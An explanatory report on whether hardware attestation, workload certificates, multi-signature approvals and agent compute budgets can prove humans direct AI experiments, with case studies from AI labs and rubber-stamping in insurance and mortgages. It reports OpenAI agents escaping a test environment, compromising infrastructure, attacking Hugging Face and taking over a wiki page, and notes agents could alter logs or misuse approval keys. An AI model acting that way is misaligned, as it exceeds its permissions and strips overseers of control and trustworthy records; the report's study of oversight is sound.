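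5. The auditor checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the chip's identity key and then to Nvidia. An online service at Nvidia confirms that none of the certificates has been revoked. The auditor then compares the measurements with those that the expected software should produce.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the built-in key and the start-up check, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the exchange with the verifier.

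The nonce lets the auditor know that the chip signed the report after the nonce went out and before the answer came back. Without the nonce, Alder could save a good report in March and send it again in April.

A GPU's report covers the GPU and its firmware, but Alder's program starts on an ordinary processor (CPU), which has to produce its own report. On systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a verifier can check both together, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only if both reports are valid, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The CPU's report includes a measurement of the software loaded at launch. If that software includes Alder's comparison program, changing one line of the program changes the measurement, but the measurement may not cover the program if the machine downloads it after launch.

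Chip makers built these features for confidential computing, which protects Alder's secrets. An auditor who wants to learn what Alder is doing needs a more detailed statement.

### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed receipt for one job. It would tie the devices and the program to a declared purpose and a time. Baker and colleagues outline how chips could produce such certificates:

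1. When Alder loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or serving users, and where in memory the model's weights and the data will be.
2. Trusted system software on the cluster checks the declaration against the code and the data as the job runs.
3. The software checks any rule that applies, such as a requirement to test the model for dangerous abilities.
4. The chips sign a certificate and keep a count of how many they have issued.

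The second step is the hardest. The software has to examine activity inside the cluster, not just what leaves it at the end, because a company could hide the trained model's weights inside harmless-looking output. During training, for example, chips repeatedly pool their results to update the weights, which produces a recognisable pattern of data movement. Baker and colleagues list reliable checks of this kind as an unsolved research problem.

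The count prevents Alder from quietly deleting a certificate. If the chips' count is 41 and Alder hands over 40 certificates, one is missing. The auditor sends a nonce with the request for the count too, so that Alder can't reuse an old answer with a lower count. Each certificate can also include its chip-hours, which an inspector can add to the ledger described earlier.

"Purpose" has a narrow meaning in this design. The declaration would identify the data-mixture job as training, but would not include Alder's reason for running it, which was to compare two mixtures. Alder could add that reason, and the table shows how much the certificate would then prove.

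| Entry in the certificate | What the hardware could confirm | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 device identities | Genuine chips took part | Who was directing them |
| Hashes of the program and settings | The job used exactly these files | Who wrote or chose them |
| Type of work: training | The chips' activity fits training | Why Alder wanted the training |
| Stated reason: "compare two data mixtures" | Nobody changed the words after the chips signed them | Whether the words are true, and who thought of the comparison |
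| One week in April, 172,032 chip-hours | The job used this much time | Whether anyone was following the results |

### A separate processor that writes the receipts

Petrie and colleagues propose giving the task to a second processor. In their design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can access everything going in and out. The design would be open source so that rival countries could inspect it.

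The guarantee processors would sign receipts for small pieces of work and combine them. In Alder's job, each chip would perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in the week. The processors could add up 1,024 receipts of that size to get 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, then issue a single statement that the job used fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An outsider would learn that the job was below a limit, but not its exact size.

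The processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to start a very large run without a licence. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could set the rules. An owner could also make a binding commitment by setting a rule that even the owner can't remove for a fixed period and that others can confirm is in place.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a device can't detect malicious intent, which is not a technical property a chip can observe, or establish who really benefits from a job. It also can't show whether a human directed the job, because an engineer and an AI agent can submit identical files.

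One idea in the proposal does concern people directly. The device could require an authenticated connection to an individual human user. This would make it harder for a company to evade limits on a model's size by linking several smaller models, a method in which one model's output might be presented to the next as if a person had typed it. The requirement would help to separate people's requests from those of programs, but only as reliably as the login identifies the person.

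### What exists and what is still research

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it yet.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Attestation that builds on current commercial chips | Near-term |
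| Attestation that could withstand a hostile government | Requires R&D |
| Detailed attestation of AI workloads | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used confidential computing to test AI systems for safety. Developers have also already released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software.

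The Blackwell paper describes systems with several GPUs and encrypted links between them, so Ansari's main reservation about Nvidia's system, that it worked on only one GPU at a time, is now out of date. But with eight chips per server, Alder's job would need 128 servers, and a certificate for the whole job would have to connect the reports from all of them.

Ansari cites an estimate that more ambitious mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take another four years before enough data centres had the new hardware. All these protections are weaker against someone who physically possesses the chips, because current products were not designed mainly to guard against that.

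### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are the use of chip identity closest to becoming law. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network may have caused the delay. The method usually identifies a country at best.

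Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It concludes that such checks would produce useful leads on smuggling at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends following up the leads with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers.

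In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make exporters secure advanced chips against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, which could be a location check or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company could move chips before an expected inspection.

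The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia, which is a member of the association, did not confirm this. The company already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

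Another objection is that mandatory location features could introduce security flaws, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that timed checks protect privacy and would let officials approve more exports. The reply addresses the fear of surveillance but not the risk of new flaws.

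*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill and had the approval of the last senator they needed. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had listed three bills for inclusion, one of which was the Chip Security Act. None of them was yet law.

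A chip's location adds little evidence of human direction. It could show that Alder's chips were in Norway, but the person or program choosing their work could be anywhere.

### A job that needs several signatures

A chip could also require signatures from several people before starting a job. Existing proposals apply this idea to governments. Petrie and colleagues, for example, describe approval by several states. Ansari compares such schemes to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, but found no prototype.

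The same method could work with the keys of named employees. Suppose Alder and Birch agree that any job above 100,000 chip-hours needs signatures from two of three people: the research manager, the head of research and the head of finance.

1. Alder gives each of the three a private key on a small security device and records whose key is whose. Birch loads the public keys and the two-signature rule into the guarantee processors.
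2. The engineer's request goes into a job file. The file contains hashes of the code and data, the number of chips, the maximum running time, the reason for the job, an expiry date and a unique number.
3. Two of the three people review the file and sign it.
4. The guarantee processors check that the signatures come from two different keys on the list, that the code and data match the hashes, and that nobody has used the job's number before. The job then starts.
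5. The processors include both signatures in the workload certificate.

This would be far better evidence than the Slurm comment "Approved by research manager". Nobody could add the approval afterwards, and if someone changed the settings after the manager signed, the job would not start. The signatures would also apply to only one run, whereas Google's check on approved software lets one code review cover many runs.

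If Alder made the rule a binding commitment for a year, its managers couldn't drop it in a busy month, but the rule could still be written loosely. Petrie and colleagues allow licences for a whole class of activity as well as for a specific run. A licence for "data experiments, April to June" with two signatures would be a standing authorisation, and an agent could submit hundreds of jobs under it.

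### Why a valid signature doesn't prove a judgement

When the processor checks a signature, it performs a calculation with three inputs:

check(public key, job file, signature) → valid or invalid

None of the inputs to the signature check describes the person. A valid signature means that someone or something used the matching private key on that exact file. The chips would accept it whether the research manager spent an hour on the request, signed forty requests in a row, or left the security device plugged in where an agent on the same laptop could use it. They would also accept it if Alder had moved the key to a server that signs every request within budget.

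Better devices can rule out some of these possibilities. If the device needs a touch for every signature, an agent can't use it alone. A fingerprint reader makes it likely that the right person was there. But neither shows that the person read the request before approving it. The manager also reads a summary on a screen while the device signs a hash, so faulty or malicious software could display one job and submit another for signing.

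Alder's own list links each key to a name. If Alder listed a key under "research manager" but gave it to a program, the signatures would still pass. To detect this, an auditor would have to meet the key holders, or at least check how Alder issued the keys.

Workload certificates also leave out refusals, because a request that the manager turned down never ran as a job. Petrie and colleagues note that a licence proves its own existence, but that proving nobody issued one is technically harder. Alder's approval system would therefore also have to keep signed refusals, and an auditor would need a way to tell whether any were missing.

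### Cost, secrecy and power over the chips

New hardware would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Designers also often can't repair a security flaw in a chip after manufacture, and chip companies dislike security features that reduce speed. These problems matter most for treaties between rival states. A company that wanted credible approval records could keep its existing chips, have its scheduler check the signatures, and use ordinary attestation to show that nobody had altered the scheduler. This would offer less protection against a determined cheat than new hardware would.

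Signing jobs also takes people's time. If OpenAI's research chips ran only week-long jobs of Alder's size, they would run about 850 a week, and two signatures on each would make 1,700. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of signatures but leave more computing unsigned.

Companies also worry that certificates could reveal what they are working on and who is in charge of it. Combined receipts work well for numerical questions. For example, a processor could report that jobs with two valid signatures used 90% of the month's chip-hours, without disclosing any code or names. But a processor can't check whether the stated reasons make sense. For claims that a device can't check automatically, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. They add that an AI agent might one day do this job,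 but that would mean relying on an AI to check whether people are in charge.

The most serious objection is that whoever decides which signatures a chip requires can easily stop other people's work. A licence that needs regular renewal is in effect a remote off-switch. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving such power to the few countries that produce them, and doubts that better engineering can remove the conflict.

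Petrie and colleagues propose dividing the licensing power among several governments and guaranteeing that some computing is allowed whatever the licensing authority does. The guarantee would be hard to change later, so any loophole might be permanent. Baker and colleagues mention a milder arrangement in which a company issues its own licences and an outsider can see but not veto them. This seems clearly preferable for evidence of human direction, because an auditor needs to know who approved a job but doesn't need the power to block it.

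The key holders inside a company would also have power, including the power to delay jobs. Ansari lists signatories who don't respond as an unsolved problem. If Alder's job waited for a manager on holiday, 1,024 reserved chips would sit idle, costing about $49,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. Alder could let jobs start automatically after a day without an answer, or give a program a spare key. Either would keep the chips busy but would also let a job run without any person's approval.

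## Who starts the work when AI agents run the experiments?

A rule that two people must sign each job suits a company where people submit jobs one at a time. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed that agents now do much of the work between a person's idea and a running experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic say that their people still choose the goals. At Google DeepMind, agents reportedly control some of the research compute. Most published figures measure running time, text or code, so they are only indirect evidence of who decides what the chips do.

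### Three ways to share out the decisions

Alder's data team has 600,000 chip-hours for the quarter. Suppose its engineers now work with agents all day. In the simplest arrangement, a person launches each job. An engineer asks an agent to write the code for the data-mixture comparison, reads it and submits the job through the portal. But the agent may have suggested the comparison and the engineer agreed to it. In that case, their conversation is better evidence of whose idea it was than the login.

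An agent can also launch jobs within a budget that people set. Alder's agent, for example, ran forty small experiments on a grant of 172,032 chip-hours. Each used about 4,300 chip-hours, and a manager has to approve only jobs above 100,000, so the approval system contains no request for any of them. An investigator would need to read both the grant and the job entries, because the entries show no human choice and the grant doesn't show any of the decisions about what to test.

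An agent could also divide the budget. Suppose the heads of research and finance hand all 600,000 chip-hours to an agent. In April, it puts 300,000 into data mixtures, 200,000 into removing duplicate text and 100,000 into translated text. In May, it moves 150,000 from mixtures to duplicate removal because the early results look better. The scheduler still charges every job to an account, but the account now leads to a table that the agent edits instead of to a person who decided how many chip-hours that purpose should get.

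| Arrangement | Initiator in the logs | Record of approval | Where to look for the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person launches each job | The engineer, or a portal acting for the engineer | One request and one answer for each large job | The request, and the conversation that led to it |
| An agent launches jobs within a budget | The agent, its sub-agents or a shared service account | One grant that covers many jobs | The purpose, size and expiry date of the grant, and any job that the manager cancelled or changed |
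| An agent divides the budget | The agent or its sub-agents | One total for the quarter, then transfers made by the agent | The total, the limits on transfers, and any transfer that a person reversed |

The wording of the goal matters as much as the budget. An agent told to "find a better data mixture" has little room to choose a purpose, but one told to "improve the next model" with 600,000 chip-hours can divide the compute among purposes even if nobody edits a budget table. An investigator needs the instruction itself to tell these cases apart. A company may also use all three arrangements on the same day, with a person launching one large run while agents launch hundreds of small ones.

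### How OpenAI counts its agents' work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) has the most detailed figures. In it, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

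By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked. To get the figure, OpenAI converts the agents' running time into standard eight-hour days:

3.1 agent-workdays × 8 hours = 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the total includes sub-agents started by other agents, and that several agents can run at once. Four agents running for 6.2 hours each would produce the figure. An engineer might have started all four, or started one that then started the other three. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the engineer made four decisions to start work in the first case and one in the second.

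Running time is also a poor measure of how much the agents achieve, since a slow agent adds more hours than a quick one doing the same task. OpenAI's figures cover most but not all of its agent use. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as "researchers", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI reports what it costs to run the agents but not how much compute their experiments use, which is the biggest omission for this subject. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, uses more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These amounts are small compared with the cost of experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, the data-mixture comparison would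 cost about $344,000. An agent could submit that job in a minute, and $7,000 of agent time is only 2% of its cost.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company also had much more compute, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Whatever the cause, the average experimenter now has more experiments to keep track of.

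### Do the agents plan the research?

According to OpenAI, people still choose what the company researches and which findings it follows up, and they decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. Two of its measurements are relevant to this claim.

One analysis sorts the agents' output by type of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens they produced.

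This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because writing down a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing code. Suppose Alder makes 100 decisions about which experiments to run, agents make 60 of them, and each takes 200 tokens to write down. The agents' planning would come to 12,000 tokens. If they also wrote 10 million tokens of code, planning would make up about 0.1% of their output, even though they made most of the decisions. The share of all planning decisions that agents made would be a more useful figure. To calculate it, OpenAI would have to count people's decisions as well.

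The other measurement is how often people step in. OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine tasks that researchers had given to agents, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

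An intervention is better evidence of human direction than a share of tokens, because it shows that a person altered work in progress. However, the count of interventions doesn't distinguish between a researcher who tells the agent to study a different question and one who supplies a missing file name. It also leaves out failed tasks, some of which may have ended because a researcher judged the idea hopeless and stopped the work. An investigator would want to find those decisions.

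Udinmwen reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. An agent that notices a training run going wrong is well placed to stop or restart it. If agents gain permission to cancel jobs, a cancellation will be evidence of a person's choice only when the user ID on it belongs to a person.

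OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), a follow-up with the same main title, also examines where researchers spend their time. This could be more informative than counting tokens. Human direction could increase even while agents do most of the work if researchers use the hours they save to choose between experiments, but it could fall if they use them to launch more agents.

Agents are also replacing some conversations between colleagues. OpenAI's researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its office hours. An Anthropic employee called each question that goes to the company's model, Claude, "a lost bid for human collaboration". Requests to colleagues are useful evidence of why someone ran an experiment, because people asking for help usually explain what they are trying to do.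 That explanation may now exist only in the record of a session with an agent, which the company would have to keep.

### Anthropic's agents and the problem that people chose

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic says engineers direct and review the code instead of typing it. Agents can also delegate hours of work to other agents.

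A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a clear case of agents launching experiments within limits that people set. The project tested roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers defined a floor, the weak supervisor's performance alone, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other, and they closed 97% of the gap over 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of compute. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

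People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Records of such a project would therefore show human direction in the problem statement and the rubric. The rubric counts as evidence because it determined which results the agents pursued, and a different one would have led to different experiments, but it is easy to overlook.

The project was also cheap. At $2 per chip-hour, $18,000 would pay for 9,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the compute for the data-mixture comparison. Alder's agents could run eleven such projects before their total use reached the threshold at which a single job needs a manager's consent.

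A person's instruction can be much less specific than a rubric. In another of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes. Claude chose the tests, but the engineer had chosen the goal, and a short message might be the only record of it.

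Whether people will keep choosing the goals depends partly on how much better than AI they are at it. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, in both engineering and research. The company also tested a more modest skill, picking the next step in an investigation. It asked various models what they would do next at 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

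The result suggests that companies will have a growing incentive to let agents choose the next experiment. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor. Anthropic expects the human role to narrow at each step, and warns that human review could become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude's output.

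METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This estimate doesn't show who chose the experiments, because agents could double the pace of research whether people chose all of them or none.

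The review also shows that evidence from inside a company can be hard to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out details that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Companies would probably object to publishing records of who chose which experiment for the same reason, since a list of experiments and their purposes would reveal many of their research ideas.

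Anthropic has proposed publishing some of this information regularly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These measures could be more informative together than separately. A figure for compute allocation would become evidence of human direction if it came with a record of who made the allocation.

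### Do Google DeepMind's agents hold a budget?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was already writing most of the company's production code. The 88% is compatible with Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of code written by Claude because the two companies counted different things. If an engineer tells an agent what to change and the agent writes every line, Anthropic would count the change as AI-written, and Google DeepMind would count it as human-steered.

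Google DeepMind's figure comes closer to measuring human direction, but it combines two different roles. A person who steers a change influences its purpose, while a person who contributes to it might only fix a line. The remaining 12% or so of changes needed neither steering nor contributions from a person. A share of code changes also can't be converted into a share of compute, because one change may correct a typo and another may start a thousand runs.

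AI agents at Google DeepMind now control a share of the company's compute and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model, according to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models there. He said this on the company's podcast in November, as reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). In Faisal's account, the agents decide which experiments to run, manage the resource budgets and carry out the work.

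"Manage" could describe two of the arrangements at Alder. An agent manages a budget if it keeps forty experiments within a fixed number of chip-hours, or if it moves compute from one line of research to another. Faisal's headline suggests the second, but the description, which paraphrases Kavukcuoglu, fits both. Google DeepMind has not disclosed what share of its compute the agents control or which experiments they may run. Faisal adds that the podcast did not make clear which steps need approval or how often people review the agents' work.

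How much people direct the work depends mostly on how much compute the agents control and whether anyone reviews and rejects their plans. Two companies could truthfully say that agents control part of their research compute and still differ widely on this. If the agents hold 1% of it and a manager reviews their plans every Monday, the arrangement is ordinary delegation. If they hold half and nobody has turned down a plan since the summer, people have little influence over what the agents do with that half.

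Google DeepMind's main safeguard is that it doesn't reward the agents' step-by-step reasoning during training. Kavukcuoglu said this leaves their intentions unfiltered, so people can read an agent's plan in ordinary language before it acts. If the company keeps this reasoning, it could be an excellent record of where an experiment came from, such as whether the agent followed a researcher's suggestion or considered five options and picked one by itself. The record would be evidence of human direction only if someone read the plan in time to change it.

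According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal reports him saying that full recursive self-improvement is still far away. These statements are compatible, because AI systems can contribute a great deal by assisting scientists without carrying out the whole process themselves. But we can learn little from such general terms about who starts the work.

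### What happened when OpenAI stopped some of the work

A company's ability to stop its agents is easier to observe than its reasons for starting them. OpenAI had to stop its agents in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they had escaped a testing environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This seems to be the clearest documented case of agents using compute for a purpose nobody authorised.

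OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It published figures on how the restrictions affected its GPUs, including those for Astra, its most capable new model.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What happened to the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs isolated software environments for training, then restored it with more restrictions | Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work |
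| 20 July to 6 August | It tested its new safety and security measures; the two-week pause also fell in this period | Most of the compute for Astra experiments went to these tests |
| 7 August | After early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it limited the model to more secure research environments | In the following week, Astra's GPU allocation fell a further 59.2%, and allocation to other models rose 17.2% |

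The increase for other models made up for about 85% of Astra's decline. These percentages are enough to estimate how OpenAI had divided the GPUs before 7 August:

0.172 × other models' GPUs = 0.85 × 0.592 × Astra's GPUs

The other models therefore had about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra. For every 1,000 GPUs in the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, the change would have looked roughly like this:

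| Use | Before the restriction | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 255 | 104 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

Astra's share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only 2%.

OpenAI restricted one model, Astra, and its compute dropped by more than half within a week. This is good evidence that the company could stop particular work. A completed job might have run regardless of what anyone wanted, but here a decision changed what the chips did. The public account attributes that decision to the company as a whole. To connect it to people, an investigator would need the order to restrict Astra, the name of whoever gave it, and the login that changed the settings.

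The figures are much weaker evidence about who redirected the compute. OpenAI mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for it, which would be a human choice. But a scheduler would produce a similar pattern without anyone making a new decision, because when Astra's jobs can't run, it gives the free chips to the next job in the queue. Agents with unspent budgets could also use the free chips.

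OpenAI's own logs could show which of these explanations is right. If the extra jobs were already queued before 7 August, the scheduler probably just moved down the list. If researchers submitted them afterwards, or a manager raised their priority that week, people redirected the work. If agents submitted them under budgets from July, the important human decision came earlier, when someone granted those budgets.

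The August restriction applied to one model and wasn't meant to leave chips idle, so the steady total doesn't show that people were unable to reduce OpenAI's computing. The company concludes that compute subject to new controls will naturally be put to other uses, and that people discussing whether to slow AI should consider those uses. Agents may strengthen this tendency, because an agent with a standing budget can immediately propose a worthwhile experiment for 150 idle GPUs, while an engineer needs time to think of one.

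The July shutdown is harder to interpret than the August restriction. Reinforcement learning fell partly because OpenAI chose to pause it and partly because teams had to rebuild their workflows around the new restrictions, and a total across all the chips doesn't separate the two causes. The shutdown also came after the agents had compromised the infrastructure. People could stop the work once they knew about it, but the job records hadn't prevented the misuse.

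Agents that can break into research infrastructure might also be able to alter logs stored there, including the entries that identify them as the initiators. A company that relies on such logs should send copies to a system that its agents can't reach. Even then, the public would depend on the company to report what the logs contained. Fortune also reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

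## When does a human sign-off hide the lack of a decision?

Even if Alder keeps its approval log where no agent can reach it, and every approval in it comes from the research manager's own account, the manager may have decided nothing. Rubber-stamping, which means approving without the information, time, authority or willingness to decide otherwise, leaves the same log entry as a careful decision. Evidence of it has to come from elsewhere, such as the speed of the approvals or the approver's testimony. Much of what we know about rubber-stamping comes from health insurance, mortgages and ride-hailing, where patients, borrowers and drivers had good reason to challenge the people who signed.

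### What a real approval needs

An approval affects what the chips do only if the approver could have refused and might have done so. That takes five things.

| Condition | What Alder's research manager would need | What would suggest its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The purpose of the data-mixture job, its cost, and the other work waiting for the chips | The request contained only a job name and a chip count |
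| Time | Long enough to read the request before the run starts | Forty approvals in one minute |
| Competence | Enough knowledge of training data to recognise a pointless comparison | The manager can't explain what the job tested |
| Authority | The power to refuse, with the result that the job doesn't run | A refused job ran the next day under another account |
| Willingness | Readiness to say no, and no penalty for doing so | The manager's bonus depends on keeping the chips busy |

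If even one condition is missing, the approval no longer reflects a real decision. An expert with no time and a manager with time but no power to refuse will both end up approving whatever arrives. Sterz, Baum and colleagues give a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), where an overseer needs power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, suitable intentions and self-control. Self-control would cover tiredness, which matters to anyone near the end of a long queue of requests.

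### Too many approvals in too little time

The American health insurer Cigna uses a program to compare each claim for certain tests with a list of the diagnoses that justify them. If the test and the diagnosis don't match, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the refusal, because many states require a medical review. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

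One medical director at Cigna refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. Former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

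The doctors also had little reason to slow down. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases each had cleared, and the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient appealed over a $350 blood test, and an outside doctor found the test justified seven months after it was done.

People at Cigna did make real decisions, but earlier. In 2014, officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. In a presentation, they estimated that Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, save about $2.4 million and give customers a "negative" experience. Cigna added the test. Those officials had information, alternatives and the power to choose, and their choice settled thousands of cases in advance. But each letter to a patient carried the signature of a doctor who had probably decided nothing. An approval log can mislead in the same way if it names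 the manager who clicked to approve a job, when someone in finance had really made the choice by writing a budget rule a year earlier.

American mortgage companies had a similar scandal in 2010, known as robo-signing. In many states, a lender had to give the court a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan before it could take a borrower's home. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without that knowledge, or about one per working minute. At another firm, DocX, staff signed other people's names, so the signature "Linda Green" appeared in several handwritings. In 2012, five large mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion.

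The key-based signatures described earlier would make fraud like DocX's much harder, because each key belongs to one named person. They would not have stopped the employee at GMAC, who signed his own name. A correct result also doesn't show that anyone checked. Federal regulators who sampled foreclosure files found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, even though many of the sworn statements were worthless.

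A manager who approves a request within seconds may have considered it earlier. If Alder's log shows that the manager opened the request for the data-mixture job at 09:14:05 and approved it four seconds later, the manager can't have read it then, but may have spent an hour on the same comparison at Friday's planning meeting. A long interval is even less informative, since people leave browser tabs open during lunch. Timing is most useful when there are too many cases for any earlier discussion to have covered them, as at Cigna.

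### Two employees and a fraud signal

Uber uses software with dozens of rules to look for fraud by its drivers. When four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts, Uber said that a specialised team had investigated each case and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, so the case depended on whether the employees had a meaningful role. A Dutch district court accepted Uber's explanation and ruled that they did, according to the law firm De Clercq.

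The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to an article from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), whose author had advised the drivers' lawyer. The review team worked in Kraków. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent.

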